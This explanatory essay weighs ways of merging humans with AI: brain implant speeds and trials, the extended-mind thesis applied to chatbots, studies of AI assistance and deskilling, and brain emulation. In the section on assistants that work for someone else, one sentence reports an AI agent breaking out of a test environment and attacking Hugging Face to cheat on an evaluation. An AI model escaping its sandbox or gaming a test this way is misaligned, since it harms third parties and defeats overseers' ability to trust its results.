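Angle's main objection in *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces* concerns experience. He invents a carnival game in which a screen shows a cat or a dog, and the player throws a basketball into the left hoop for a cat and the right hoop for a dog. Each picture calls for a one-bit decision. A paralysed player could hear "It's a cat", answer "Left" and have a robot throw the ball, but would miss everything enjoyable about the game. Angle also points out that a small message can need a detailed recording. For example, a traffic camera must take a sharp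 picture of a number plate, although the plate has only a few characters.

Paradromics is developing high-rate implants, so Angle has an interest in the answer, but both points are sound. They justify more electrodes to get better accuracy and richer sensation. He largely concedes the point about the speed of thought, writing that, judged purely by tasks, present implants are already fast enough for people to run robot bodies through a chat window.

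More electrodes also pick up signals that the user never meant to send. A sensitive implant might detect a word that the user is reading silently, considering or deliberately holding back. Jiang argues that such a signal becomes communication only when the user selects and confirms it, which takes time. Software can speed up communication considerably by predicting the rest of a sentence, as a phone does, so that the user has less to confirm. Beyond some point, the slowest step is the user deciding what to say. Engineers could remove the confirmation step, but an AI would then act on its guesses about what the user wants.

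Sending skills into the brain poses a different problem, because skills also depend on the body. A pianist's skill involves muscles, hearing and hand shape as well as patterns in the cortex, so copying one pianist's brain activity into someone else would not make that person a pianist. Stimulation might shorten the practice a learner needs. Jiang leaves open whether a device could write facts or abstract concepts directly into the brain.

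### Would more cortex help?

Zheng and Meister's argument only partly applies to Kurzweil's proposal. Their figure of 10 bits a second is the rate at which information goes into and comes out of deliberate behaviour. Within the cortex, a single neuron can transmit about that much by itself. Artificial cortex that exchanged signals with neighbouring biological cortex would not have to send everything through conscious thought.

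Connecting a brain to a computer might not make thought any faster. Zheng and Meister estimate that the human prefrontal cortex, which is heavily involved in planning, has enough neurons to run 5,000 fruit flies, yet people still follow one train of thought at a time. If a shortage of neurons isn't what causes that limit, adding more in a data centre won't remove it. Meister told Scientific American that the reason for the limit is "a deep mystery". In the same article, the neuroscientist Anthony Zador suggested that "no amount of neural engineering may be able to bypass it".

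Speed is also a poor measure of intelligence. A chess grandmaster and a beginner each consider one line of play at a time, and their moves carry roughly the same number of bits, but the grandmaster's are much better. An extended neocortex could conceivably improve people's choices without speeding them up, by supplying better memories and recognising subtler patterns. The 10-bit estimate is therefore a strong objection to Musk's claim that the fingers are the problem, but a weaker one to Kurzweil's. The harder problem for Kurzweil is that nobody knows how to make a machine work as part of someone's cortex.

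### What implants have achieved

Vinge's 1993 figures are useful for comparison. He gave 100 bits a second for a link that would help stroke patients and about a million bits a second for a link to the optic nerve. The table compares speeds for producing language with and without a BCI, assuming five characters per word and one bit per character, with no deduction for errors.

| Method | Words per minute | Bits per second |
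|---|---|---|
| BCI, attempted handwriting | 18 | 1.5 |
| BCI, speech (Stanford, 2023) | 62 | 5.2 |
| BCI, speech (Neuralink, 2026) | 75 | 6.3 |
| BCI, speech (UC San Francisco, 2023) | 78 | 6.5 |
| Typing by an advanced typist | 120 | 10 |
| Spoken narration | 160 | 13 |

Neuralink published its speech result in October 2026. A participant with ALS reached 75 words a minute in the first week of use, with a word error rate of 5.8 percent on a vocabulary of 125,000 words. The Stanford system's error rate was 23.8 percent with a vocabulary of the same size. The Neuralink figures come from one person, and the company has not said whether 75 was an average or a peak. *马斯克旗下脑机公司Neuralink新突破* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese news report, adds that the trial plans to enrol about six people and mainly measures safety over the first twelve months. *ALS Patient Speaks Again After Neuralink Turns His Thoughts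 Into Spoken Words* (Quintet, 2026) describes a video, released by Neuralink a month earlier, of the trial's third participant talking through the implant.

A team at UC Davis has better evidence of everyday usefulness. Its participant, who also has ALS, used a speech BCI at home for 19 months and produced more than 180,000 sentences in over 3,800 hours, according to 江流川 (2026), in *让渐冻症患者开口的马斯克，还不是第一名*. Constantin (2026) reports in *UC Davis brain implant lets ALS patient speak with 99% accuracy* that the system was 99 percent accurate and helped him work full time. He averaged between six and seven hours of use a day and less than one sentence a minute, so the speed of the link can't have limited the conversation for most of that time.

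These devices are still below Vinge's 100 bits a second by any reasonable count. Seventy-five words a minute is 50 bits a second at eight bits per character, the way computers commonly store plain English text. Wolpaw's formula gives about 20 bits a second if all 125,000 words are equally likely. Patients have still gained a great deal from these slower links.

Vision is much further from its target, Vinge's figure of a million bits a second. That is about a tenth of what a human retina sends to the brain, on an estimate that Xie and Alanwar cite, and close to the output of a guinea pig's retina. In a trial published in 2025, a newer retinal chip called PRIMA enabled many people with macular degeneration, a disease that destroys central vision, to read letters and words. That result makes Zheng and Meister's 2024 verdict on retinal implants look too harsh. They had judged the implants a failure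 because all the patients were still legally blind and the major companies had gone out of business. PRIMA has 378 pixels. If each carried one bit thirty times a second, the chip would deliver about 11,000 bits a second, roughly a hundredth of Vinge's figure.

Neuralink's vision implant, Blindsight, bypasses the eye and the optic nerve. It turns a camera's images into electrical pulses in the visual cortex, which should make the user see spots of light called phosphenes. Musk said the device was ready and awaiting regulators' approval (Loupia, 2026, *Elon Musk promet de rendre la vue aux aveugles*). On 3 December 2026 he said the first human implant was imminent (zhangguanghua, 2026, *Elon Musk Says First Neuralink Blindsight Implant Is Coming Soon*). So far Neuralink has tested it in animals, including a blind cat, and there are no human results to compare with Vinge's million bits.

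### Devices in development

Most implants are still experimental. In addition to its speech trial, Neuralink is running trials in which people with paralysis control computers and robotic arms. China has approved an implant called NEO for medical use, which helps people with spinal cord injuries grasp objects with a powered glove. A device like this can change a patient's life with very few commands, since opening and closing cover much of what a hand does.

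Other developers want to avoid putting wires into the brain. Focused ultrasound can pass through the skull and make neurons more or less likely to fire. Ultrasound can also read brain activity by tracking changes in blood flow, which lag behind the neurons by a second or more. It may be good at showing what state a brain is in, or which of a few actions a person is planning. But conversation at 75 words a minute, which is more than one word a second, would be very hard to decode from so slow a signal.

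Merge Labs, a company that Sam Altman co-founded, is working on ultrasound among other methods. Its name recalls his 2017 essay, in which he called a merge "probably our best-case scenario". The Debrief's *Altman’s Merge Labs Joins the High-Stakes Race to Merge Human Minds* reported in August 2025 that investors valued the company at $850 million before it had fully launched. OpenAI invested in January 2026, so a leading AI developer now also has a stake in linking people to AI. Merge Labs' valuation rests on expectations, as it has not yet shown a device that connects a brain to a computer.

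In September 2026 Kurzweil himself became an adviser to Subsense, a Californian start-up at an even earlier stage. Subsense wants people to inhale charged nanoparticles through the nose. Once the particles reached the brain, magnetic coils in a cap would use them to stimulate neurons or read their activity. Oreskovic reports that Subsense had raised $27 million and was doing preclinical work, including experiments on mice. The cap shown at the announcement was a non-working mock-up. Subsense plans to start with medical uses and sell to consumers later. Even a working version would be a long way from a cloud neocortex, which would have to exchange detailed signals with a large part of the brain at once.

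### Restoring and enhancing

A device that restores a lost ability doesn't necessarily improve a normal one. An implant that produces 75 words a minute is an enormous improvement for someone who has to pick out letters with an eye tracker. A healthy person who speaks at 160 words a minute would need brain surgery to use the same implant, and would then communicate about half as fast as they do by speaking.

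Restoration is also technically easier than enhancement. A speech BCI uses brain areas that already control speech, and a retinal chip feeds a visual system that already processes signals from the eye. Enhancement as Musk or Kurzweil envisions it needs a connection in addition to the existing ones, which Vinge expected to be far harder. Thirty years of progress with patients has barely addressed that problem.

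No trial has shown that an implant can raise a healthy person's mental abilities above their normal level. Current trials are unlikely to show this, because they recruit people who have lost a function and measure how much of it returns. The three human studies on Neuralink's *Clinical Trials* page, for example, are for people with paralysis, severe speech impairment or severe vision impairment.

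A fair test of enhancement would give healthy volunteers the same AI system twice, once through an implant and once through a screen, keyboard and microphone. Otherwise researchers would credit the implant with the AI's effects. Regulators would also have to accept the risks of brain surgery in healthy people, which are much harder to justify than the same risks in a patient who can't speak.

Patients may first exceed normal ability in a narrow task. An implant can skip the delay between a command in the brain and the movement of a muscle, so a paralysed person might one day move a cursor faster than any able-bodied user. That would enhance the person's reaction speed, but it wouldn't make them think faster.

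## Merging through everyday use of AI

Some writers think people can merge with AI without an implant. They argue that merging depends on how much of a person's thinking runs through software, and that signals can pass through a screen and the ears just as well. Zheng and Meister's estimate that human thought runs at about ten bits a second supports this view, because a faster channel would then add little. Ordinary products such as phones, search engines and chatbots could therefore be augmentations. They count only if they raise a person's mental abilities, and people can depend heavily on a product that doesn't.

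### Altman's essay and its sequels

The best-known version of the claim comes from *The Merge*, an essay Altman published in 2017, two years after co-founding OpenAI. Altman thought humans and machines had already been merging for a few years, and that this was hard to notice because it was gradual. People in Silicon Valley liked to guess the year of the merge, with most guesses between 2025 and 2075, but he didn't think it would happen in a single year.

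Altman argued that phones already tell people what to do and when, social media feeds determine how they feel, and search engines determine what they think. He wrote that no single person understood the algorithms any more, that they optimized for the goals their makers had set in ways no human could have worked out, and that he found them very hard to resist. He also described a cycle in which people build more computing power and AI uses it to design better chips, which he thought probably could not be stopped.

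From there the merge could take many forms. People could put electrodes in their brains, or "we could all just become really close friends with a chatbot". He wanted a merge because he expected two species with the same ambitions to come into conflict, and he thought humans would be the first species to design its own descendants. Computing hardware and the number of capable AI researchers were both growing exponentially, so he expected it to happen sooner than most people thought.

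Altman's examples don't fully support his claim that the merge had begun. They show software influencing people, but a feed that keeps someone scrolling past midnight does not improve their mental abilities. Eight years later, in *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman used the same feeds, which had been his main evidence for the merge, as his example of misaligned AI because they exploit people's short-term preferences at the expense of their long-term ones.

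The 2025 essay has better evidence, namely systems that greatly increase their users' output. Altman still held that "the merge happens slowly". He expected many people to live much as before and some to choose to "plug in" once fast brain-computer interfaces existed. He is also backing that form of the merge through Merge Labs. OpenAI's *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026) presents such interfaces as a natural way for anyone to interact with AI.

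In 2026 Altman's emphasis moved towards human control. He wrote in May that OpenAI wanted tools to "augment and elevate people". Torres (2026), in *The "Merge" With AI Has Already Begun*, finds this remark hard to reconcile with the 2017 essay. In July Altman said that humanity was now in the singularity. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*, points out that Altman pictures it starting while people are in control and daily life seems normal. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which Altman wrote with the company's president, Greg Brockman, in November, calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

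A week later he said the limit need not last forever "because I think people will get smarter" (Sanders, 2026, *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near*). According to a Chinese translation of the interview on 凤凰网, he had in mind machines that explain difficult things better, advances in biology, and brain-computer interfaces. Of these, only the better explanations could come from everyday use of a chatbot.

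### The extended mind

Philosophers asked whether a tool could be part of someone's mind long before chatbots were useful. In *The extended mind*, Clark and Chalmers (1998) argued that it could. According to a footnote, they are listed in order of how strongly they believed the thesis, so Andy Clark was more convinced than David Chalmers.

Clark and Chalmers discuss the computer game Tetris, in which players fit falling shapes into slots. Turning a shape by 90 degrees in the head takes about a second. Turning it on the screen takes about 0.3 seconds, including the time to select the button, and players often do this to find out whether the shape fits at all. Clark and Chalmers then imagine a player with a brain implant that turns shapes as fast as the button does. The implant's work seems to be part of the player's thinking. The button does the same job outside the skull, and they see no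 reason why the location should matter. Philosophers now call the rule behind this argument the parity principle, which says that a process that would clearly count as thinking if it happened in the head counts as thinking wherever it happens.

Their other main case is about beliefs. Inga hears of an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, and goes there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes whatever he learns in a notebook that he always carries. When he hears of the exhibition, he looks up the address in his notebook and goes to the museum. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street before he opened the notebook, just as Inga believed it before she recalled the address. A critic could object that Otto believes only that the address is in the notebook. But that adds a step to the explanation of everything Otto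 does, and nobody explains Inga's actions by her beliefs about her own memory.

They name four features that make the notebook a clear case:

- Otto rarely acts without consulting it when it would be relevant.
- He can get at the information without difficulty.
- He automatically accepts what he finds.
- He consciously accepted the information at some time in the past, which is why it is there.

They considered the last condition debatable, since people may pick up beliefs without noticing. They thought the Internet of 1998 would probably fail several of the conditions unless the user was unusually reliant, skilled and trusting.

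### A present-day assistant compared with the notebook

Some people now use AI about as constantly as Otto uses his notebook. Lake (2026) quotes Altman's rough generalisation that older people treat ChatGPT as a replacement for Google, while college students treat it as an operating system. Programmers may rely on AI even more. In *Why Sam Altman is against a single superintelligence* (Cheeky Pint, 2026), Altman recalls a day when Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, stopped working inside the company. His host joked that everyone had forgotten how to code. "Not all the way", Altman answered, but the outage had made people wonder. Such an outage doesn't disqualify the tool, since Otto can't read his notebook in the shower and Inga can't consult her memory while asleep. The tool only has to be there most of the time its user needs it, as AI is for heavy users.

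Getting the right answer from an AI model can be surprisingly hard, even though anyone can speak to a phone. *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (Bean et al., 2025) describes an experiment in which 1,298 people in Britain read descriptions of medical problems and were asked what might be wrong and where to seek help. Given the descriptions directly, the language models named a relevant condition about 95 percent of the time. People who consulted the same models did so in fewer than 35 percent of cases, no better than a control group using whatever sources they liked. Some left out important symptoms, and others failed to pick the right suggestion from the reply. Newer models ask better questions, so the gap may have narrowed. Still, knowledge that a person can retrieve only by asking skilfully is less like the address in Otto's notebook than it seems.

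Automatic trust is the difficult condition for AI assistants to meet. Otto can trust his notebook because he wrote it himself, but assistants still make mistakes, so a sensible user checks anything important. The more carefully people check, the less the assistant resembles Otto's notebook, while those who trust it automatically are the most exposed to its errors.

Most of what an assistant produces fails the condition of past acceptance because the user has never seen it before, but what it has stored about the user can meet it. A student who tells a chatbot about deadlines, allergies and half-finished ideas, and relies on it to bring them up later, is using it much as Otto uses his notebook. Altman wants to give ChatGPT "infinite, perfect memory", and VKTR notes that this could make it very hard to leave the product.

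An AI assistant may store some of a person's memories, while its new answers remain closer to advice from a colleague. *Generative midtended cognition and Artificial Intelligence* (Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo, 2024) proposes a category between the two. "Midtended" describes creation that a person partly directs and partly hands to an outside process. For example, someone who accepts a suggested ending to a sentence may come to mean something they had not planned to say.

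### An assistant that works for someone else

Unlike Otto's notebook, an AI assistant pursues goals and belongs to a company with goals of its own. This is a reason to deny that the assistant is part of the user's mind. Erler and Müller (2025) warn in *AI as IA* that a manufacturer could design an AI adviser to nudge users towards choices that benefit the company or its business partners. An agent may also pursue its task by means that nobody wanted. Quiroz-Gutierrez reported that in July 2026 an agent running on two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face to cheat on an evaluation.

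For Clark and Chalmers, at least, having goals can't completely rule something out as part of another person's mind. They allow that in an unusually interdependent couple, one partner's memory could play the notebook's role for the other, and partners have goals. They also suggest that a waiter could store a regular customer's beliefs about the customer's favourite meals. But the customer formed those beliefs. If the waiter began recommending whatever the restaurant needed to sell, the customer would have good reason to stop trusting him, and trust was one of the conditions.

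The company can also change the assistant for all its users at once. Clark and Chalmers asked whether Otto would believe an entry that someone else had put in his notebook, and left the question open. The same question arises each time a commercial assistant is updated. If the assistant were part of the user, changing it without permission would be something like interfering with the person, as Clark and Chalmers recognised when they discussed the moral consequences of their view. Few companies treat it that way in their terms of service. The objection is therefore strong against present products, but weaker against a system that the user owns, can inspect and can keep unchanged.

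In *Position*, Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou (2026) instead want designers to treat AI as part of the self and to make safety a property of the person and the system together, with each constraining the other. That is a sensible aim for a designer, but users can constrain the system only if they are still able to disagree with it.

### What people achieve with AI

Working closely with a machine doesn't guarantee better thinking. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, by about 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than the better of the human or the AI alone, by about 0.23. The combination usually beat both when the human was stronger, but adding a human usually lowered the result when the AI was stronger. Losses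 were concentrated in decision tasks, such as spotting fake reviews, while creative tasks looked more promising.

Most of those experiments used systems that are now very old, and few allowed the long exchanges possible with chatbots. The pattern is still worrying for anyone who hopes the merge will keep people useful, because AI now outperforms people at many more tasks.

Later experiments used generative AI in real work. In *The Cybernetic Teammate*, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 776 professionals at Procter & Gamble to develop product ideas alone or in pairs, with or without AI. Pairs without AI produced ideas 0.24 standard deviations better than those of people working alone without it. The improvement was 0.37 for individuals with AI and 0.39 for pairs with AI. Individuals with AI thus did at least as well as pairs without it. Adding a second person barely raised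 average quality when AI was available, although pairs with AI produced more of the very best ideas. The experiment didn't test AI alone, so it can't show how much the professionals contributed.

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker et al., 2025) describes a trial that randomly allowed or forbade AI on 246 tasks done by 16 developers on projects they knew well. The developers took 19 percent longer when AI was allowed. They had expected it to save them 24 percent of the time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20 percent, so people can evidently feel augmented by AI even when they are working more slowly.

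METR, the research organisation behind the study, repeated it with newer tools and reported in February 2026 that AI was now probably speeding developers up rather than slowing them down. Developers from the original group took about 18 percent less time with AI, and newly recruited ones about 4 percent less, although both estimates were too uncertain to rule out no effect. Some of that uncertainty arose because between 30 and 50 percent of the developers said they were holding back some tasks that they did not want to do without AI. This made it harder to compare work done with and without AI, and probably hid part of the benefit.

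### Skill when the AI is gone

People who prefer working with AI may still be able to work without it. Evidence on skill loss comes mostly from medicine and education, and each study has an important limitation.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres in the three months before and the three months after they introduced AI to highlight possible growths. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4 to 22.4 percent. The drop is alarming because these were experienced doctors. But the study was not randomised, and a change in patients or workload could explain some of the drop.

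*Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani et al., 2025) reports a randomised trial in which nearly a thousand Turkish high-school students received different kinds of help with mathematics practice. Students with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot did 48 percent better in practice than students without a chatbot, but 17 percent worse in a later exam taken without it. Students with a second version, which gave teacher-prepared hints and avoided giving the answer, did 127 percent better in practice and about as well in the exam as students without a chatbot. Both versions used the same model, so much of the harm came from the way the ordinary chatbot gave help.

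Adults learning something new show a similar effect. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers to complete tasks with an unfamiliar software library. Those with an AI assistant averaged 50 percent on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67 percent for those without one. They finished the tasks slightly faster, but the difference could have been due to chance. Participants who asked the assistant to explain concepts did well on the quiz, while those who had it write the code did badly. However, participants chose how to use the assistant, so the better learners may have been more curious to begin with. The research came from Anthropic, which sells AI assistants and had no commercial reason to want this result.

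*Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025), by Kosmyna and colleagues, attracted more attention than any of these studies, but its evidence supports only weaker conclusions. People who wrote essays with ChatGPT showed weaker connections between brain regions on scalp recordings than people who wrote unaided, and most of the ChatGPT users could not quote from an essay they had just finished. The study had 54 participants, and only 18 returned for the session in which people switched methods. Weaker connectivity during a task also doesn't show that people have lost ability, since any tool that saves effort might produce it.

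The classroom and programming studies show people failing to acquire a skill, not losing one they had. Only the Polish study bears directly on loss, and it covers three months. Nobody has yet followed adults for years to see whether general reasoning declines with heavy use of AI. Gutoreva and colleagues blame unstructured delegation, in which people hand over judgment along with the work. The results in Turkey fit that explanation well. Altman made the same distinction among his own customers in an interview that Singju Post transcribed, saying that some people use ChatGPT "not to think" and others use it to think more than they ever have.

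### Augmenting a person or thinking for them

Erler and Müller reserve "enhancement" for changes in how a person functions. A calculator doesn't qualify, because it does the multiplication for its owner, who remains as poor at it as before. They put tools that only improve results in a broader category, intellectual augmentation, and suspect that most near-term AI advisers belong there. By contrast, *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (Clark, 2025) holds that it is basic human nature to build thinking systems that combine biological and other parts. If so, a calculator may change the person who uses it, and so may writing, which would make it difficult to call any literate person "unaugmented".

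Taking the tool away can't settle this disagreement, because Clark and Chalmers expect performance to fall when the external part of a mind is removed, just as it would if a surgeon removed part of the brain. The drop in the Polish doctors' detection rate, which is a sign of damage on one view, could therefore be a sign of integration with the tool on the other.

It is more informative to test the AI without the person. If the AI does equally well alone, the person was not contributing to the answer. Suppose an assistant is right in 90 cases out of 100. A user who accepts all its answers also scores 90. A user who corrects five of its ten errors but wrongly overrules it twice scores 93. Another who corrects the same five errors but wrongly overrules it fifteen times scores 80. Gutoreva and colleagues suggest measuring how far people's conclusions depart from the AI's suggestions, but in this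 example departures raise the score only when they correct more errors than they introduce.

This test still leaves out the person who chose the question. Altman expects AI to favour people with good ideas and no team to build them, and such a person may accomplish a great deal through AI without understanding any of the work. An employer with brilliant staff may do the same. It would be odd to say that either has become more intelligent just because they can do more. To "get smarter" in the way Altman's proposed limit on AI requires, people would have to be able, after using AI, to explain what it did or solve a new problem of the same kind. Shen and Tamkin's quiz tested roughly that, and programmers in the AI group did worse on average.

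## Running human minds on computers

Uploading would replace the brain with software, whereas chatbots and implants leave it in place. Moravec and Chalmers both thought people would eventually have to give up biology altogether to keep up with machines. An uploaded mind could in principle run faster than a brain, and anyone with enough hardware could copy it.

So far nobody has uploaded even an insect, although a start-up announced in March 2026 that it had.

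### Three forms of uploading

Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, describes three forms that differ in what happens to the original brain.

In destructive uploading, technicians freeze a brain and record its neurons and their connections layer by layer. They then load the record into a computer model that simulates how neurons behave. The procedure kills the patient if they are still alive. Many people expect this form of uploading to become feasible first. Biologists already slice and image small brains in a similar way, though they usually preserve the tissue with chemicals.

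Gradual uploading would replace a working brain one neuron at a time. A tiny device would attach to a neuron, learn how it responds to its inputs, and take over once it could imitate the cell well enough. This would continue until no biological neurons remained. If every replacement worked perfectly, the person would behave as usual throughout and might notice nothing. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, so finishing within a year would mean replacing about 2,700 every second. No such device exists, and the best electrode arrays can record from several thousand neurons at once but cannot replace any.

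Nondestructive uploading would scan the brain in full detail and leave it intact, so the person and the upload would both exist afterwards. Chalmers wrote that no suitable scanner was on the horizon, and that is still true. According to *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), scans from outside the skull can't pick out single neurons. Even invasive methods record from at most about a million neurons in a mouse, or roughly 1 percent of its brain.

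An engineer could succeed at any of these and leave open whether the upload is conscious or is the original person.

### The emulation pipeline

Most technical work concerns the destructive form, known as whole brain emulation. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) set out the standard plan in *Whole Brain Emulation*, after a workshop in Oxford. In their terms, a simulation reproduces what a system does, while an emulation also reproduces the internal causes of that behavior.

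Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate the difference with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model might imitate the writer's style and opinions very well, but it would probably invent an answer if asked about a childhood memory the diary never mentions. An emulation of the writer's brain would either have the memory or report that it was missing.

The plan has five steps:

1. Preserve the brain so that its fine structure survives.
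2. Slice it and image every slice. The thinnest nerve fibres are about 50 nanometres across, and the workshop settled on a resolution of 5 by 5 by 50 nanometres.
3. Reconstruct the wiring. Software aligns the images, traces each neuron from slice to slice and finds the synapses, the junctions where neurons pass signals. People correct the errors.
4. Infer how each part behaves, including the type of each cell and the strength of each synapse.
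5. Run the model on a computer, with a real or simulated body and surroundings.

To run a human mind on a computer, engineers need a complete list of the brain's parts and connections, and the rules by which each part changes from moment to moment. They don't need to understand how the brain produces thought, because intelligence should follow from the parts, as it does in a biological brain.

Whole brain emulation depends heavily on what Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation. An engineer can emulate an old computer by copying its logic and ignoring the electrons, because small variations in the currents don't change the results. In a turbulent fluid, however, tiny disturbances grow until they affect the whole flow. If brains are like computers in this respect, an emulation can ignore everything below some level of detail, but if they are like turbulent fluids, it will fail.

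In an informal poll, most workshop participants put the level of detail an emulation would need between networks of firing neurons and chemical concentrations inside parts of each cell. Two thought that early emulations might have to represent individual protein complexes. Seventeen years later, Zanichelli and colleagues still listed the necessary level of detail as a central unresolved question.

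### The size of the task

A cubic millimetre of brain tissue contains 10^15 10-nanometre cubes. At two bytes per cube, images of that tissue take up 2 petabytes. Images of a mouse brain, which is about 500 cubic millimetres, would need an exabyte, or 1,000 petabytes. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a human brain would need 2 to 2.8 zettabytes, more than two thousand times as much. The best compression methods shrink such images up to 128-fold, so a human brain would still need 16 to 22 exabytes.

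| Animal | Neurons | Wiring mapped down to synapses | Models so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm *C. elegans* | About 300 | Whole nervous system | Crawling and simple navigation |
| Fruit fly | About 167,000, including the nerve cord | Whole brain and nerve cord | Circuits for feeding, grooming and vision |
| Mouse | About 70 million | One cubic millimetre, 0.2 percent of the brain | Patches of cortex, with much of the wiring inferred |
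| Human | About 86 billion | One cubic millimetre, less than a millionth of the brain | Human-sized networks of simplified neurons |

The mouse sample comes from the visual cortex and contains about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. Mapping it took more than 150 scientists more than seven years, according to NIH's *Scientists map unprecedented detail of connections and visual perception*. The next target is ten cubic millimetres, which is expected to produce tens of petabytes of data, according to a Harvard grant abstract, NIH's *BRAIN CONNECTS* (2024). In the human sample, researchers had fully checked only 104 of roughly 16,000 neurons.

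The cost of mapping a brain has fallen fast, from an estimated $16,500 per neuron for the worm to about $100 in recent work on young zebrafish. At that price, a mouse brain would cost $7 billion and a human brain $8.6 trillion. E11 Bio (2024), which is developing a cheaper method, estimated between $7 billion and $21 billion for a mouse, with more than 95 percent going to people who correct the software's mistakes. That estimate may already be too high. Zanichelli and colleagues report that newer AI tools have brought the cost of correction down to about the cost of imaging. If the same held for a whole mouse brain, the total would be around $1.4 billion, based on E11 Bio's figures for the other steps.

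A complete mouse map therefore looks like a matter of money and a few more years, but the Allen Institute, which is working on that map, considers electron microscopy of a whole human brain impossible because of the amount of data. The American government's programme, described in the NIH BRAIN Initiative's *From the BRAIN Director*, aims for a complete wiring diagram of the mouse brain but only a lower-resolution one of the human brain. A lower-resolution map could show where the long fibres run but not the individual synapses, where the workshop's participants expected much of the difference between individual brains to lie.

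### What a wiring diagram leaves out

Biologists call a complete wiring diagram a connectome. It amounts to a large table A, in which the entry A_ij is the number of synapses from neuron j to neuron i. The usual way to run one treats each neuron as a leaky bucket that fills with incoming signals and fires when it is full. In simplified form:

τ dV_i/dt = −(V_i − V_0) + w Σ_j s_j A_ij x_j(t)

V_i is the voltage of neuron i, and V_0 is its resting voltage. The constant τ sets how quickly the voltage leaks back to rest. The signal x_j(t) is the train of spikes arriving from neuron j, and s_j is +1 if that neuron excites its targets and −1 if it inhibits them. When V_i reaches a threshold, neuron i fires and its voltage resets.

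The connectome supplies A, and software can guess s_j from the appearance of the synapses, but the other parameters have to come from elsewhere. In a 2024 model of the fly brain by Philip Shiu and colleagues, every neuron had the same resting voltage, threshold and τ, and the modellers found a single value of w for the whole brain by trial and error. The model still correctly identified pathways for feeding and grooming, so the wiring alone must carry much information about what the circuits do.

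Real neurons differ in all these respects. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, lists what the table omits, including the exact strength and delay of each synapse and the electrical properties of each cell. The usual images also show little about neuromodulators, chemicals that change how whole groups of neurons respond. They don't show the rules by which synapses strengthen or weaken with experience. A copied brain without those rules might keep old memories but fail to form new ones.

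Biologists published the connectome, or neural wiring map, of the worm *C. elegans* in 1986, but forty years later nobody has faithfully emulated its 300 or so neurons. In one experiment that Zanichelli and colleagues describe, researchers used light to switch on neurons in the worm's head and measured the response in others, covering 23,433 pairs. The signals often did not follow the paths that the wiring predicted, because some travelled as chemicals outside the synapses. The most advanced models of the worm can produce a realistic zigzag crawl. Another model, trained on recordings, predicts neural activity for about 20 seconds.

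Lack of effort is part of the explanation. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation, and tools for recording from a moving worm are recent. But the worm was supposed to be the easy case, and it has proved difficult even though a map of its nervous system has been available for four decades.

### The fruit fly announcements

Work on the fruit fly has moved faster. In October 2024 the FlyWire consortium published the connectome of a female fly's brain, with 139,255 neurons and more than 50 million synapses. That map did not include the nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord, which turns commands from the brain into movements. Scientific Frontline's *Complete Fruit Fly Connectome Mapped* (2026) reports that a team led from Harvard and Princeton published a map of an adult's entire central nervous system in June 2026.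 In September, Berg, Beckett and colleagues published one for a male, with 166,700 neurons, in *Sexual dimorphism in the complete Drosophila male central nervous system connectome* (2026). The male map took the equivalent of 44 years of human labour, according to MRC LMB's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system*.

Between the publication of the 2024 and 2026 maps, the chief executive of Eon Systems, a San Francisco company, wrote, "We've uploaded a fruit fly". The company released a video of a virtual fly walking towards food, stopping to clean its antennae and eating, with flickering neurons displayed alongside.

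Eon Systems' own technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), is much more modest. Eon connected Shiu's brain model to an existing virtual fly body. Every 15 milliseconds, events in the virtual world activate sensory neurons in the model, and the software reads the activity of a few neurons that normally carry commands out of the brain, of which a real fly has more than a thousand. The team chose by hand how strongly each of the neurons it reads should affect the body. Separate controllers, trained to imitate real flies, then move the legs. Eon acknowledges that the activity in the visual system is "somewhat decorative" and barely affects the fly's behavior.

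Preserving Hope's *No, we haven’t uploaded a fly yet* points out that a short script could replace the connectome by making the fly groom when it is dusty, feed when it tastes sugar, and otherwise walk. The video would look much the same, because the body model can already produce all three behaviours. This objection is decisive against the video as evidence of an upload, though the activity inside Shiu's brain model may still be realistic. The announcement, reproduced in Human Progress' *The first multi behavior brain upload*, also cites 95 percent accuracy in predicting motor behaviour, but that figure is for the earlier brain model, which had no body.

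Two weeks later, Bing Wen Brunton's team at the University of Washington responded with its own demonstration. In *The digital sphinx*, the team attached a model of the worm's connectome to a virtual fly body and used reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error, to train the connection between them. The combined model learned to walk on six legs. Eon set its connection by hand instead of training it, but the experiment still shows that a convincing walk is very weak evidence that the right brain is controlling the body. Srinivas Turaga of the Janelia Research Campus said in The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* that a random network might do just as well. Shiu, who now works at Eon, agreed in the same article that the company had not made a full copy of a fly and said he might prefer the term "digital twin".

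A virtual fly doesn't need a connectome. Janelia's *Artificial intelligence brings a virtual fly to life* describes one that walks and flies under the control of an ordinary artificial neural network trained on the movements of real flies. It is a very good simulation but is not presented as an emulation.

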